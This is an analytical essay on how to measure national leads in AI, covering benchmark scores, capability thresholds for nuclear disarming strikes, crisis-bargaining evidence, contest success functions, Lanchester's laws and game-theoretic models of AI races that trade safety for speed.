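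AI tests give a rough idea of when more attempts can make up for a weaker model. On CAISI's PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. If DeepSeek's model had a 44 percent chance on every task and each attempt were independent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 69 percent of the time, and at least one of three 82 percent. Three copies of the weaker model would then beat one copy of the stronger, if someone could tell which answer was right. But a score of 44 percent could also mean that the model always solves 44 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more copies would add nothing. Real models are somewhere between these two cases, and an average score doesn't show where.

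Extra chips can also make each answer better. OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, performed better when it used more computing power for each answer. A country with nine times the chips could therefore run fewer AI workers and let each one think for longer, which would reduce a rival's advantage in quality. How much this helps depends on the task.

For the most difficult cyberattacks, giving a weaker model more attempts may not be enough to match a stronger one. In the American and British evaluators' browser test, the best American models fully exploited 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 fully exploited none. Even if Kimi K3 had a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt, and its attempts were independent, nine attempts at every flaw would exploit only about seven flaws on average. If its chance was zero, spending nine times the computing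 power on more attempts would still exploit none.

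## The case for absolute gaps and thresholds

A leader may be unable to achieve some strategic goals until its capability reaches a threshold, $T$, regardless of how many attempts it makes or how capable its rival is. People often conflate this claim with the claim that the leader's advantage depends on the absolute gap, $L-F$. The next table shows how the two claims differ if $T$ is 100.

| Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute gap | Who has reached 100 |
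|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 80 | Nobody |
| 105 | 95 | 1.1 | 10 | Only the leader |
| 900 | 820 | 1.1 | 80 | Both |

The leaders at 90 and 900 have the same absolute gap, and the leader at 90 has by far the largest ratio. But only the leader at 105 can do something its rival can't.

The absolute gap decides the outcome when units on the two sides cancel out and the remaining units do the damage. Suppose every interceptor stops exactly one warhead. A country with 290 interceptors takes 10 hits from 300 warheads, while one with 1,450 takes 50 hits from 1,500. The ratio of warheads to interceptors is the same, but the second country suffers five times the damage. Difference-form contest formulas use the same kind of subtraction.

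### What a disarming strike has to achieve

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that AI could put American military technology decades ahead of its rivals', but argues that this lead would be decisive only if it overcame the best nuclear deterrents those rivals could build. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale similarly defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Bostrom's definition is stricter, since a state that had disarmed its rivals would still have to control them.

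If an attack destroys a share $q$ of an arsenal of $N$ warheads, $N(1-q)$ survive. To leave no more than $k$, the attacker needs

$$q \ge 1 - \frac{k}{N}.$$

An attack that destroys 95 percent of an arsenal leaves 15 of 300 warheads, or 75 of 1,500. To leave only one warhead, it would have to destroy 99.7 percent of the smaller arsenal or 99.93 percent of the larger one.

These are averages, and an attacker would also worry about bad luck. If each of 300 warheads independently has a 1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survives is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.965 percent against each warhead.

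In practice, many warheads share a submarine, so they survive or are lost together. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would still have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

The number of surviving launchers an attacker can tolerate is an absolute number, but the capability needed to reduce the defender's force to that number rises when the defender builds more launchers or hides them better. A country can therefore raise the threshold a rival must reach without catching up in AI.

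### Whether AI could make an attacker certain enough

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think AI is unlikely to provide the near-certainty that a disarming strike requires. They wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their reasoning that November in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could try to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that could stop whatever the rival fires back.

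Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and fleets of underwater drones could keep watch. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the defender could jam the sensors or use recorded submarine noise as a decoy.

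Launchers that travel by road look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI could use this data to shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

During the Cold War, the United States held a real lead that stayed below the threshold. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike.

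An attacker also has to know that it has crossed the threshold, and nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on every submarine and launcher at once. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that belief. AI may make it harder to be sure, because the defender could use it to improve its deceptions.

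Attacking command networks avoids some of these difficulties, and Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker do it. Weapons scattered across a continent receive their orders through shared networks, so one successful intrusion could cut off many of them, and calculations that treat each warhead separately would no longer apply. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command centres. Winter-Levy thinks such systems almost certainly have vulnerabilities, but that outsiders cannot judge how serious they are. Sudden jumps in AI models' cyber abilities make the risk harder to dismiss.

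An intruder would have to remain undetected inside some of the world's best-protected networks, since discovery could set off a nuclear crisis. Because the target system is secret, the intruder could test its software only on a model built from what it knew. Even a successful intrusion might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to fire back if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system known as Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was dead.

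Winter-Levy therefore sees a cyberattack mainly as a way to delay the order to retaliate while the rest of the strike proceeds. The delay would do the most harm to missiles in silos, which incoming warheads could destroy before the order arrived, and less to hidden submarines, which could launch later.

If deterrence holds, large ratios in other kinds of power may matter little. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea. Yet Washington has not been able to force Moscow or Pyongyang to give way on the issues it cares about most. Winter-Levy says such contests depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side is more willing to risk nuclear war.

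### If AI makes the attack cheap

The strongest reply to this argument is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike must meet several demanding requirements at once, but argues that cost, not physics, has prevented states from meeting them. If AI automated most of the engineering and administration behind weapons, a leader could build the satellites, drones and interceptors it needs by the mid-2030s, while a follower could not afford enough countermeasures.

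In this scenario, radar satellites look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones then follow the submarines they find. The same radar satellites track mobile launchers. The attacker's submarines fire missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which leaves the defender little time to launch on warning. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit target the warheads that survive, so the strike can miss considerably more of them. If 15 warheads survive and the interceptors stop 90 percent of them, one or two get through.

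Pimpale's central measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other side must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs \$10 million, the defender loses a contest of spending. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to \$100,000 and the rival still pays \$1 million for each missile, the defender wins.

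The example assumes a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, but Pimpale forecasts that costs will fall by an order of magnitude. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. That could still be enough for a leader with a much larger budget, unless the rival could fool the interceptors with decoys that cost far less than missiles.

Even the tenfold saving is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 percent on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and purchased parts. Pimpale argues that some parts could become much cheaper, such as the star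 trackers that measure which way a satellite is pointing. These can cost more than \$100,000, although their components may cost only a few thousand.

Winter-Levy cites a possible American missile defence system that would cost about \$3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. At a tenth of the price, the United States could easily afford the \$17.5 billion a year, but the system would still not stop Russia's missiles. The leader would need a much larger system as well as a cheaper one. Even perfect missile defence might not be enough, because Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a country could smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory.

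Pimpale's argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt that deterrence is permanent than as a forecast for the mid-2030s. The threshold in the argument also depends partly on a ratio, because the leader can cross it only if its AI lowers its costs far enough below its rival's.

### Whether a larger arsenal helps when both sides can retaliate

If even a few surviving warheads are unacceptable, it makes no difference whether an attack destroys 50 or 90 percent of the rival's arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold roughly this view. In her summary of the interview, Rodriguez writes that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged.

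American policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation. On this view, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so destroying each enemy warhead is worth something, even if others survive. If that is right, there is no sharp threshold, and a leading state that can destroy more of its rival's weapons can make more credible threats.

Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* tested related claims and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that the side with more nuclear weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it accepts a higher risk of one and wins more crises. The data covered 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, with 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents, each counted twice, once from each side. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes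 and the ability to retaliate, Kroenig found that states with the larger arsenal were more likely to win.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that such threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking territory, and using them would have severe consequences for the challenger.

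The disagreement is smaller than it looks, as Kroenig pointed out in an online exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann, because the studies use different variables and outcomes. Kroenig compared larger and smaller arsenals in crises between nuclear powers, and a state could win by defending what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether threats changed the target's behaviour, and many of their cases involve at most one nuclear power. A superior arsenal could help a state stand firm without helping it extract concessions.

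Kroenig's result is also fragile. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis and found that an error had grouped the data into 17 clusters instead of 26, which made the estimate look more precise than it was. The original p-value, the probability of a relationship at least this strong if superiority had no effect, was 0.003. Correcting the error raised it to 0.039, and a better adjustment for the small number of cases raised it to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

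Some of the classifications are doubtful too. The data list France as a nuclear participant in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although it had no usable weapons until 1964. Estimates of the Indian and Pakistani arsenals overlap so much that it is often unclear which was larger. In a simple comparison, the link between superiority and victory is statistically significant only if India's arsenal is taken to be the larger one.

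A p-value of 0.072 doesn't show that superiority has no effect, and 26 pairs are too few to settle the question. Higgins and colleagues found that victory was more consistently related to an assured ability to retaliate than to superiority. That ability is a threshold, so their result tentatively favours the threshold view over the ratio view, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so little data.

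More data might not help much, because states choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that a state with weak forces or little at stake tends to back down early, so the states that remain as a crisis escalates are usually well matched. A large advantage might then have most of its effect before any crisis begins, where neither dataset would record it. States can also adjust their demands to their strength. If strong states demand 80 percent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 20 percent, and targets accept half the demands of each, both have the same success rate even though strong states gain four times the share.

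*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, which would explain why the results change with small differences in which cases are included or how they are coded. The evidence is too weak to show that the ratio of arsenals never matters once both sides can retaliate. But it gives little support to the idea that the leading state could keep gaining control over a nuclear rival as the ratio grew.

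### One overwhelming advantage or many

A reader of Kokotajlo's 2021 review distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, in which the leader is ahead across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, in which it is overwhelmingly ahead in a single important capability. Pursuing one leaves fewer resources for the other, because people and chips devoted to one breakthrough can't be used for everything else. The reader also expected ideas in each field to become harder to find as a project approached the level it needed, so projects with different priorities would be unlikely to end up with the same strengths, even in a gradual takeoff.

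Kokotajlo partly agreed, but suggested that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, uneven progress in each might average out. Each faction would have some breakthroughs and some failures, so the overall ability to take over could grow smoothly and stay fairly evenly spread among factions. He was unsure whether this would happen.

Whether progress averages out depends on how the capabilities combine. If strength in one field can make up for weakness in another, it probably does. If the leader needs all of them, it can't act until its weakest capability is good enough. A project with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of six independent requirements has only a 26 percent chance of meeting all six. If any one capability is enough, the leader can act as soon as its strongest is ready. A project with three independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of working has a 27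 percent chance that at least one does.

A disarming nuclear strike is close to the case where the leader needs every capability, because it has to neutralise submarines, mobile launchers and silos within minutes. It calls for a broad advantage, although good missile defence can make up for some failures. The ability to disable every command network and backup would be a tall advantage. General-purpose AI blurs the distinction between broad and tall advantages, because one system could improve sensors, software and weapons design together. A leader that met one of the six requirements would then be more likely to meet the others.

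### What a threshold means for the other measures

Suppose a leader is at 50, its follower is at 10, and a decisive capability becomes possible at 100. The leader is five times as far along but does not yet have that capability. If both double every year, the leader reaches 100 in one year and the follower in 3.3 years, so only the leader will have the capability for 2.3 years. Below the threshold, the ratio is therefore useful mainly for forecasting who will cross first and by how long.

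A leader at 105 with a follower at 95 has a far smaller lead but has already crossed the threshold. At the same growth rate, the follower will reach 100 in about 27 days. Those days have value only if the leader can use the capability in time, in which case they could be worth more than any earlier advantage. The time lead at the threshold is more informative than the ratio or the gap, but a follower can also end the leader's advantage early by finding a countermeasure. Winter-Levy accordingly compares how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast threatened states can adapt.

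The two sides may not know when such a period has begun. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors or a network of sensors across the ocean, and would probably have time to respond. But it might not notice that American AI had become much better at finding missile launchers in satellite images the United States already had.

A lead can also be dangerous before it is decisive. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives. If AI threatens deterrence, they expect countries to take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. Pimpale expects those risks to begin before anyone has built a system capable of a disarming strike. Governments that believe such a system is coming would have reason to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launching at the first warning, and target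 the leader's chip factories and data centres while they still could.

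## Formulas that turn relative strength into a chance of winning

The stronger side in a contest usually wins, but not always. Economists model this with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning based on the strength both sides commit. One of the two main families of these formulas uses the ratio of the two strengths and the other uses the difference between them, so choosing a formula raises the same question as choosing whether to measure a lead as a ratio or an absolute gap.

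### The ratio form and the difference form

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form in 1980 to study lobbying, in which companies spend money to win something from a government, such as a monopoly. If one side commits $x$ and the other commits $y$, the chance that the side with $x$ wins is

$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}.$$

A side of strength $x$ has odds of $(x/y)^m$ of beating a side of strength $y$. The exponent $m$, called decisiveness, measures how sharply a small edge raises the chance of winning. A side that is twice as strong wins 67 percent of the time if $m$ is 1, 80 percent if it is 2 and 94 percent if it is 4. At $m = 0$ strength makes no difference, and as $m$ grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, however small its edge.

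Some research races lead directly to the ratio form. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a model in which companies run separate experiments and the company with the best design takes the whole prize. If every experiment is equally likely to produce the best design, each company's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments, which is the ratio form with $m = 1$. A company that runs 900 experiments against a rival's 100 has a 90 percent chance of winning. Real research is more complicated because a laboratory learns from its earlier experiments and chooses better ones.

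The main alternative comes from Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. In the difference form,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-y)}},$$

so the odds are $e^{k(x-y)}$, and each extra unit of strength multiplies them by the same factor. Here $k$ is the decisiveness. Unlike $m$, it depends on the unit of measurement, and someone who counts soldiers in thousands needs a $k$ a thousand times as large as someone who counts them singly.

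Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compared the two forms with a simple question. Suppose we know how often two fighters beat one. Should 1,001 fighters beat 1,000 equally often, and should 2,000 beat 1,000 equally often? If two fighters beat one two-thirds of the time, the formulas give these answers:

| Fighters | Chance for the larger side, ratio form | Chance for the larger side, difference form |
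|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 1,001 against 1,000 | 50.02% | 67% |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 67% | Almost 100% |

Neither form is convincing in every case. The difference form gives one extra fighter the same effect in an army of a thousand as in a fight between three people, though it should matter much less in the army. The ratio form gives a side that outnumbers its opponent two to one the same chance of winning whether it has one extra fighter or a thousand, though a thousand might well be a more reliable advantage.

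The two forms rest on different assumptions about luck. Jia and colleagues explain that, for particular distributions of the random amount, the difference form follows if each side's performance is its strength plus a random amount, and the ratio form follows if performance is strength multiplied by a random amount. For example, added luck worth ten soldiers either way could decide a skirmish but would hardly matter between armies of 100,000. Bad weather that halves an army's effectiveness, by contrast, matters as much at any size.

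### Surrender, peace and protection for the weak

Hirshleifer objected to the ratio form mainly because neither peace nor surrender can be stable under it. In that form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose to an opponent that commits anything. If both sides disarm, either can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent with a single soldier, so peace is unstable. Surrender is also unstable, because the winner needs only a token force against an opponent that has given up, and the opponent then gains by resisting.

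The difference form allows both outcomes. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each unit of strength costs 1, and $k$ is 0.04. If neither side arms, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. The first unit of arms would raise a side's chance by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither side gains by arming. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other still values it at 100, the side that values it more commits about 66 units and the other commits none. The side that submits still has a 7 percent chance of winning, or can expect to keep 7 percent of the prize if the two sides divide it.

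Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out the cases that Hirshleifer left open. Besides peace and submission, the outcome can be insurgency, in which the stronger side keeps up a steady force while the weaker one alternates unpredictably between doing nothing and launching a large attack. The outcome can also be war, in which both sides act unpredictably.

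Better weapons can end a peace in this model. If weapons in the example became twice as effective, the first unit of arms would raise a side's chance of winning by two percentage points. That gain would be worth 2 and the unit would still cost 1, so both sides would want to arm. Ewerhart concluded that advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict and less often a way to resolve it.

Hirshleifer also argued that the ratio form fits an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form, in his view, fits wars in which the weak can retreat to refuges, information is poor and the victor becomes tired or distracted, so the loser need not lose everything.

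This protection is limited, however. With $k$ at 0.04, a side with no forces has a 7 percent chance against 66 units, but a side with 100 units has less than a 2 percent chance against 200. The ratio form with $m = 1$ would give the side with 100 units a 33 percent chance. The difference form therefore gives a side with nothing a better chance than the ratio form does, but it can give a large, outnumbered side a much worse one.

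Another of Hirshleifer's reasons was that an extra soldier seems to be worth most when the armies are nearly equal, because that soldier may turn a slight inferiority into a slight superiority. The difference form has this property. In the ratio form with $m = 2$, an extra soldier adds most to the chance of winning when the army is only 58 percent as large as its opponent. Ewerhart proved that the ratio form lacks the property whatever the exponent, as does any other smooth formula that treats the two sides alike and depends only on the ratio.

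The strongest objection to the difference form is that it handles long-term growth badly. Suppose a society's technology was at 10 units in the year 1000, 20 in 1600, 1,000 in 2020 and 1,010 in 2024. An army from 1600 would be 10 units ahead of one from 1000, and an army from 2024 would be 10 units ahead of one from 2020. The difference form would give both the same chance of winning, although one has a lead of six centuries and the other four years. The ratio form would give the army from 1600 a better chance, because it is twice as strong as its opponent, while the army from 2024 is only 1 percent stronger.

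### Lanchester's laws of battle

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester took a more direct approach in 1916 by describing how two armies wear each other down. Suppose that every fighter can aim at any enemy. The losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -b\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -a\,x,$$

where $a$ is the rate at which each fighter on the side with $x$ disables enemies and $b$ is the corresponding rate for the side with $y$. Dividing one equation by the other gives $a\,x\,dx = b\,y\,dy$, which means that

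$$a x^2 - b y^2$$

stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger value of quality times numbers squared wins, and this is why the rule is called the square law.

The law also predicts the winner's losses. If the fighters are equally good and the battle continues until one side has nobody left, the winner has $\sqrt{x^2-y^2}$ survivors. An army that outnumbers its enemy 2 to 1 loses 13 percent of its fighters, while an army with an edge of 1.1 to 1 loses 58 percent. A country with a small edge might therefore win the battle but have too few fighters left to control anything afterwards.

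An army's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its fighters, so an army half the size of its enemy needs fighters four times as good to be an equal match. Numbers matter more because extra fighters both add to an army's fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

Concentration also matters. A force of 100 would lose to a force of 140 that fought together. But if the 140 arrived in two groups of 70, the 100 would defeat the first group and have 71 left, enough to narrowly defeat the second.

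Lanchester's linear law applies when fighters can't concentrate their fire. In a guerrilla war, for instance, soldiers may shoot into an area without seeing their targets, and they hit more enemies if more are hiding there. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -b\,xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -a\,xy.$$

Now $ax - by$ stays constant, so numbers and quality count equally. An army with half the numbers needs fighters only twice as good. The winner also loses more of its force. With equal quality, each side loses the same number of fighters, so an army with an advantage of 2 to 1 loses half its force, and one with an advantage of 1.1 to 1 loses 91 percent.

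| Winner's advantage in numbers | Winner's losses, square law | Winner's losses, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 58% | 91% |
| 2 to 1 | 13% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.6% | 11% |

Having nine times as many drones or AI workers could therefore make up for an 81-fold disadvantage in quality under the square law, but only a ninefold one under the linear law.

Under both of Lanchester's laws, the side with more effective strength always wins, so neither law gives a chance of winning. Hirshleifer therefore treated Lanchester's battle as the limiting case of the ratio form in which $m$ is infinite. Hwang called this potentially misleading, because Lanchester's equations approximate a random process and work best when armies are large and unequal.

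A random version of the square law, in which every surviving fighter is equally likely to score the next hit, gives a different answer to Hwang's question about the fighters. Two fighters beat one 83 percent of the time, because they have a two-thirds chance of scoring the first hit and still have an even chance of winning if they don't. I calculate roughly that 1,001 fighters beat 1,000 between 51 and 52 percent of the time, and that 2,000 are practically certain to beat 1,000. As in the ratio form, one extra fighter matters less in a larger battle, but here the same ratio becomes more decisive as the armies grow.

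### One formula that contains both

Hwang proposed a general formula that allows for such intermediate cases:

$$p = \frac{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\kappa\,x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}\right)}{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\kappa\,x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}\right)+\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\kappa\,y^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}\right)}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the decisiveness, and $\rho$ sets where the formula falls between the difference form and the ratio form. At $\rho = 0$ it is the difference form. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it approaches the ratio form, because differences in $x^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$ approach differences in $\ln x$, and $e^{\kappa \ln x}$ is $x^{\kappa}$.

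In an arms race, $\rho$ determines how many soldiers a country has to add to keep its chance of winning the same when its rival adds one. The number is $(x/y)^{\rho}$, where $x$ is the size of the country's forces and $y$ is the size of its rival's. A country with twice its rival's forces has to add one soldier if $\rho$ is 0, about 1.4 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and two if $\rho$ is 1.

With $\rho$ at 0.5, the formula depends on the difference between the square roots of the two forces. If two fighters beat one 67 percent of the time, 1,001 beat 1,000 about 50.7 percent of the time and 2,000 almost always beat 1,000. The random version of Lanchester's square law behaves nearly the same way when the armies are large and close in size. But Hwang's estimates from real battles were closer to the ratio form.

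Hwang also remarked that the ratio form is simply the difference form applied to logarithms. The odds in the ratio form are

$$\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^m = e^{m(\ln x - \ln y)},$$

which is the difference form with $\ln x$ in place of $x$ and $m$ in place of $k$. Since nobody knows the right unit for fighting effort, Hwang suggested that choosing a formula may really mean choosing how to convert what we can count into what matters.

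Much of the dispute between ratios and differences is therefore about units. In chess, a formula based on the difference in rating points gives the stronger player the same chance of winning as one based on the ratio of strengths, if strength is measured on a scale that rises tenfold with every 400 points. Similarly, a difference on Epoch AI's capabilities index is equivalent to a ratio of METR's time horizons if a fixed number of index points always corresponds to a doubling of the horizon.

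Hirshleifer's point about nearly equal armies also depends on the unit. In the ratio form, an extra 1 percent of strength is worth most when the armies are equal, though an extra soldier is not. His point therefore counts against the ratio form only if gains in strength are measured in soldiers rather than percentages.

The dispute is substantive only once both people agree on what to count. If they count chips or soldiers, the two formulas predict different results when both sides grow. A side that has nothing also gets no chance of winning under the ratio form but some chance under the difference form, because zero has no finite logarithm.

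### The time lead a leader would need

AI capabilities have grown roughly exponentially, so the formulas can also be written in terms of time. Suppose a follower is $\tau$ behind a leader on the same exponential path with growth rate $g$ and doubling time $d$. The leader is then $e^{g\tau}$ times as strong, and putting this into the ratio form gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m g \tau}}.$$

The chance of winning depends only on the product of decisiveness, growth rate and time lead. Solving for the lead gives

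$$\tau_{\text{needed}} = \frac{1}{mg}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{d}{m}\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Doubling the growth rate halves the time lead required. A 99 percent chance of winning requires odds of 99 to 1, which takes a lead of 6.6 doublings at $m = 1$. If strength were proportional to METR's time horizons, the lead required would have fallen from 46 months to 24 as the horizons' doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6.

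| Decisiveness $m$ | Lead for a 99% chance, 7-month doubling | Lead for a 99% chance, 3.6-month doubling | Lead for a 90% chance, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 23 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The decisiveness $m$ matters as much as the growth rate. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the American lead of three to nine months in late 2026 would give a 64 to 85 percent chance of winning at $m = 1$, and 91 to 99.9 percent at $m = 4$. These figures would apply to a real conflict only if strength in it grew as fast as the time horizon, and military strength may grow much more slowly.

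The formula supports Kokotajlo's conjecture that the lead required shrinks as progress speeds up, but only if speeding up means a shorter doubling time.

The difference form gives another result. The absolute gap is $L(1-e^{-g\tau})$, where $L$ is the leader's level, so the leader's chance is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kL(1-e^{-g\tau})}}.$$

The exponent now grows with $L$, so a fixed time lead eventually becomes decisive even if the doubling time never changes. For example, a leader that doubles its strength every seven months and stays six months ahead would go from a 55 percent chance of winning to 99 percent in 32 months. Seven months later, a lead of 2.6 months would give the same 99 percent chance. In the ratio form, a constant six-month lead would have kept the chance at 55 percent.

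At the start of that example, the difference form gives an implausible result. The leader would have only a 61 percent chance of winning against a rival with no capability at all, so no lead, however long, could be decisive yet. Both this early weakness and the later certainty result from applying the difference form to raw capability, and they disappear when it is applied to the logarithm of capability, which turns it into the ratio form.

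Other growth paths change these results. If both sides add the same amount every year, a fixed time lead gives a constant chance of winning in the difference form but a shrinking one in the ratio form. If growth is hyperbolic, a fixed time lead becomes decisive in the ratio form too, but late. At $m = 1$, a two-year lead does not give a 99 percent chance until about a week before the leader's curve goes to infinity.

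### What models of the AI race assume

Several theoretical papers use contest success functions to study whether competitors in AI will sacrifice safety for speed. Their conclusions depend heavily on the decisiveness they assume.

In the best-known model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, the team with the highest performance always wins the race, however small its margin. Each team starts with a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its level of safety. The winner deploys its AI, which works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

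Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader gives up performance for safety until it is only just ahead. If it starts 0.3 units ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If it starts one unit ahead, it can choose complete safety. If the teams are level, disaster is practically certain. Only the absolute gap matters here, because each unit of safety reduces performance by a fixed amount.

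In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, letting bitter rivals see each other's capabilities can make the race more dangerous than keeping those capabilities secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tested how far this result depends on the assumption that any edge wins in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They kept the choice between safety and performance but replaced the certain victory with the difference form, whose decisiveness they could adjust. The earlier model is the case where decisiveness is infinite.

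Lower decisiveness reduces the reward for cutting corners on safety. If two states perform equally well and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, 88 percent when it is 20, and 100 percent when it is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that states choose full safety as decisiveness approaches zero.

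They also found that the warning about openness holds only in highly decisive races. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In their main numerical example, with very hostile states, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below. In a less decisive race, even closely matched states gain little by cutting safety, but a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability still takes risks in case the rival is weak too.

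Whether it would be safer for AI developers to publish their capabilities depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI. The paper suggests judging it by how sure researchers are about what further progress will require. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that they could build a bomb, and American spending rose sharply. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain the rise in spending by itself.

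Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use the difference form, but give states only two options. A state can pause, or it can race towards superintelligence and accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The chance that the leader wins if both make the same choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability and $\sigma$ is uncertainty, the inverse of decisiveness.

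Doubling the uncertainty, $\sigma$, makes a pause much easier to justify in a race between two equal states where the loser gets nothing. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival only if losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. When $\sigma$ is 0.2, which makes the race less decisive, that threshold falls to about 0.8. If the rival races instead, the threshold for pausing is 8.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 2.2 when it is 0.2.

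Roussel and colleagues interpret $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, a larger $\sigma$ makes the lead matter less to who wins. This doesn't quite represent that uncertainty, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent. To include the chance that nobody could build superintelligence, the formula would need a third outcome in which neither state wins.

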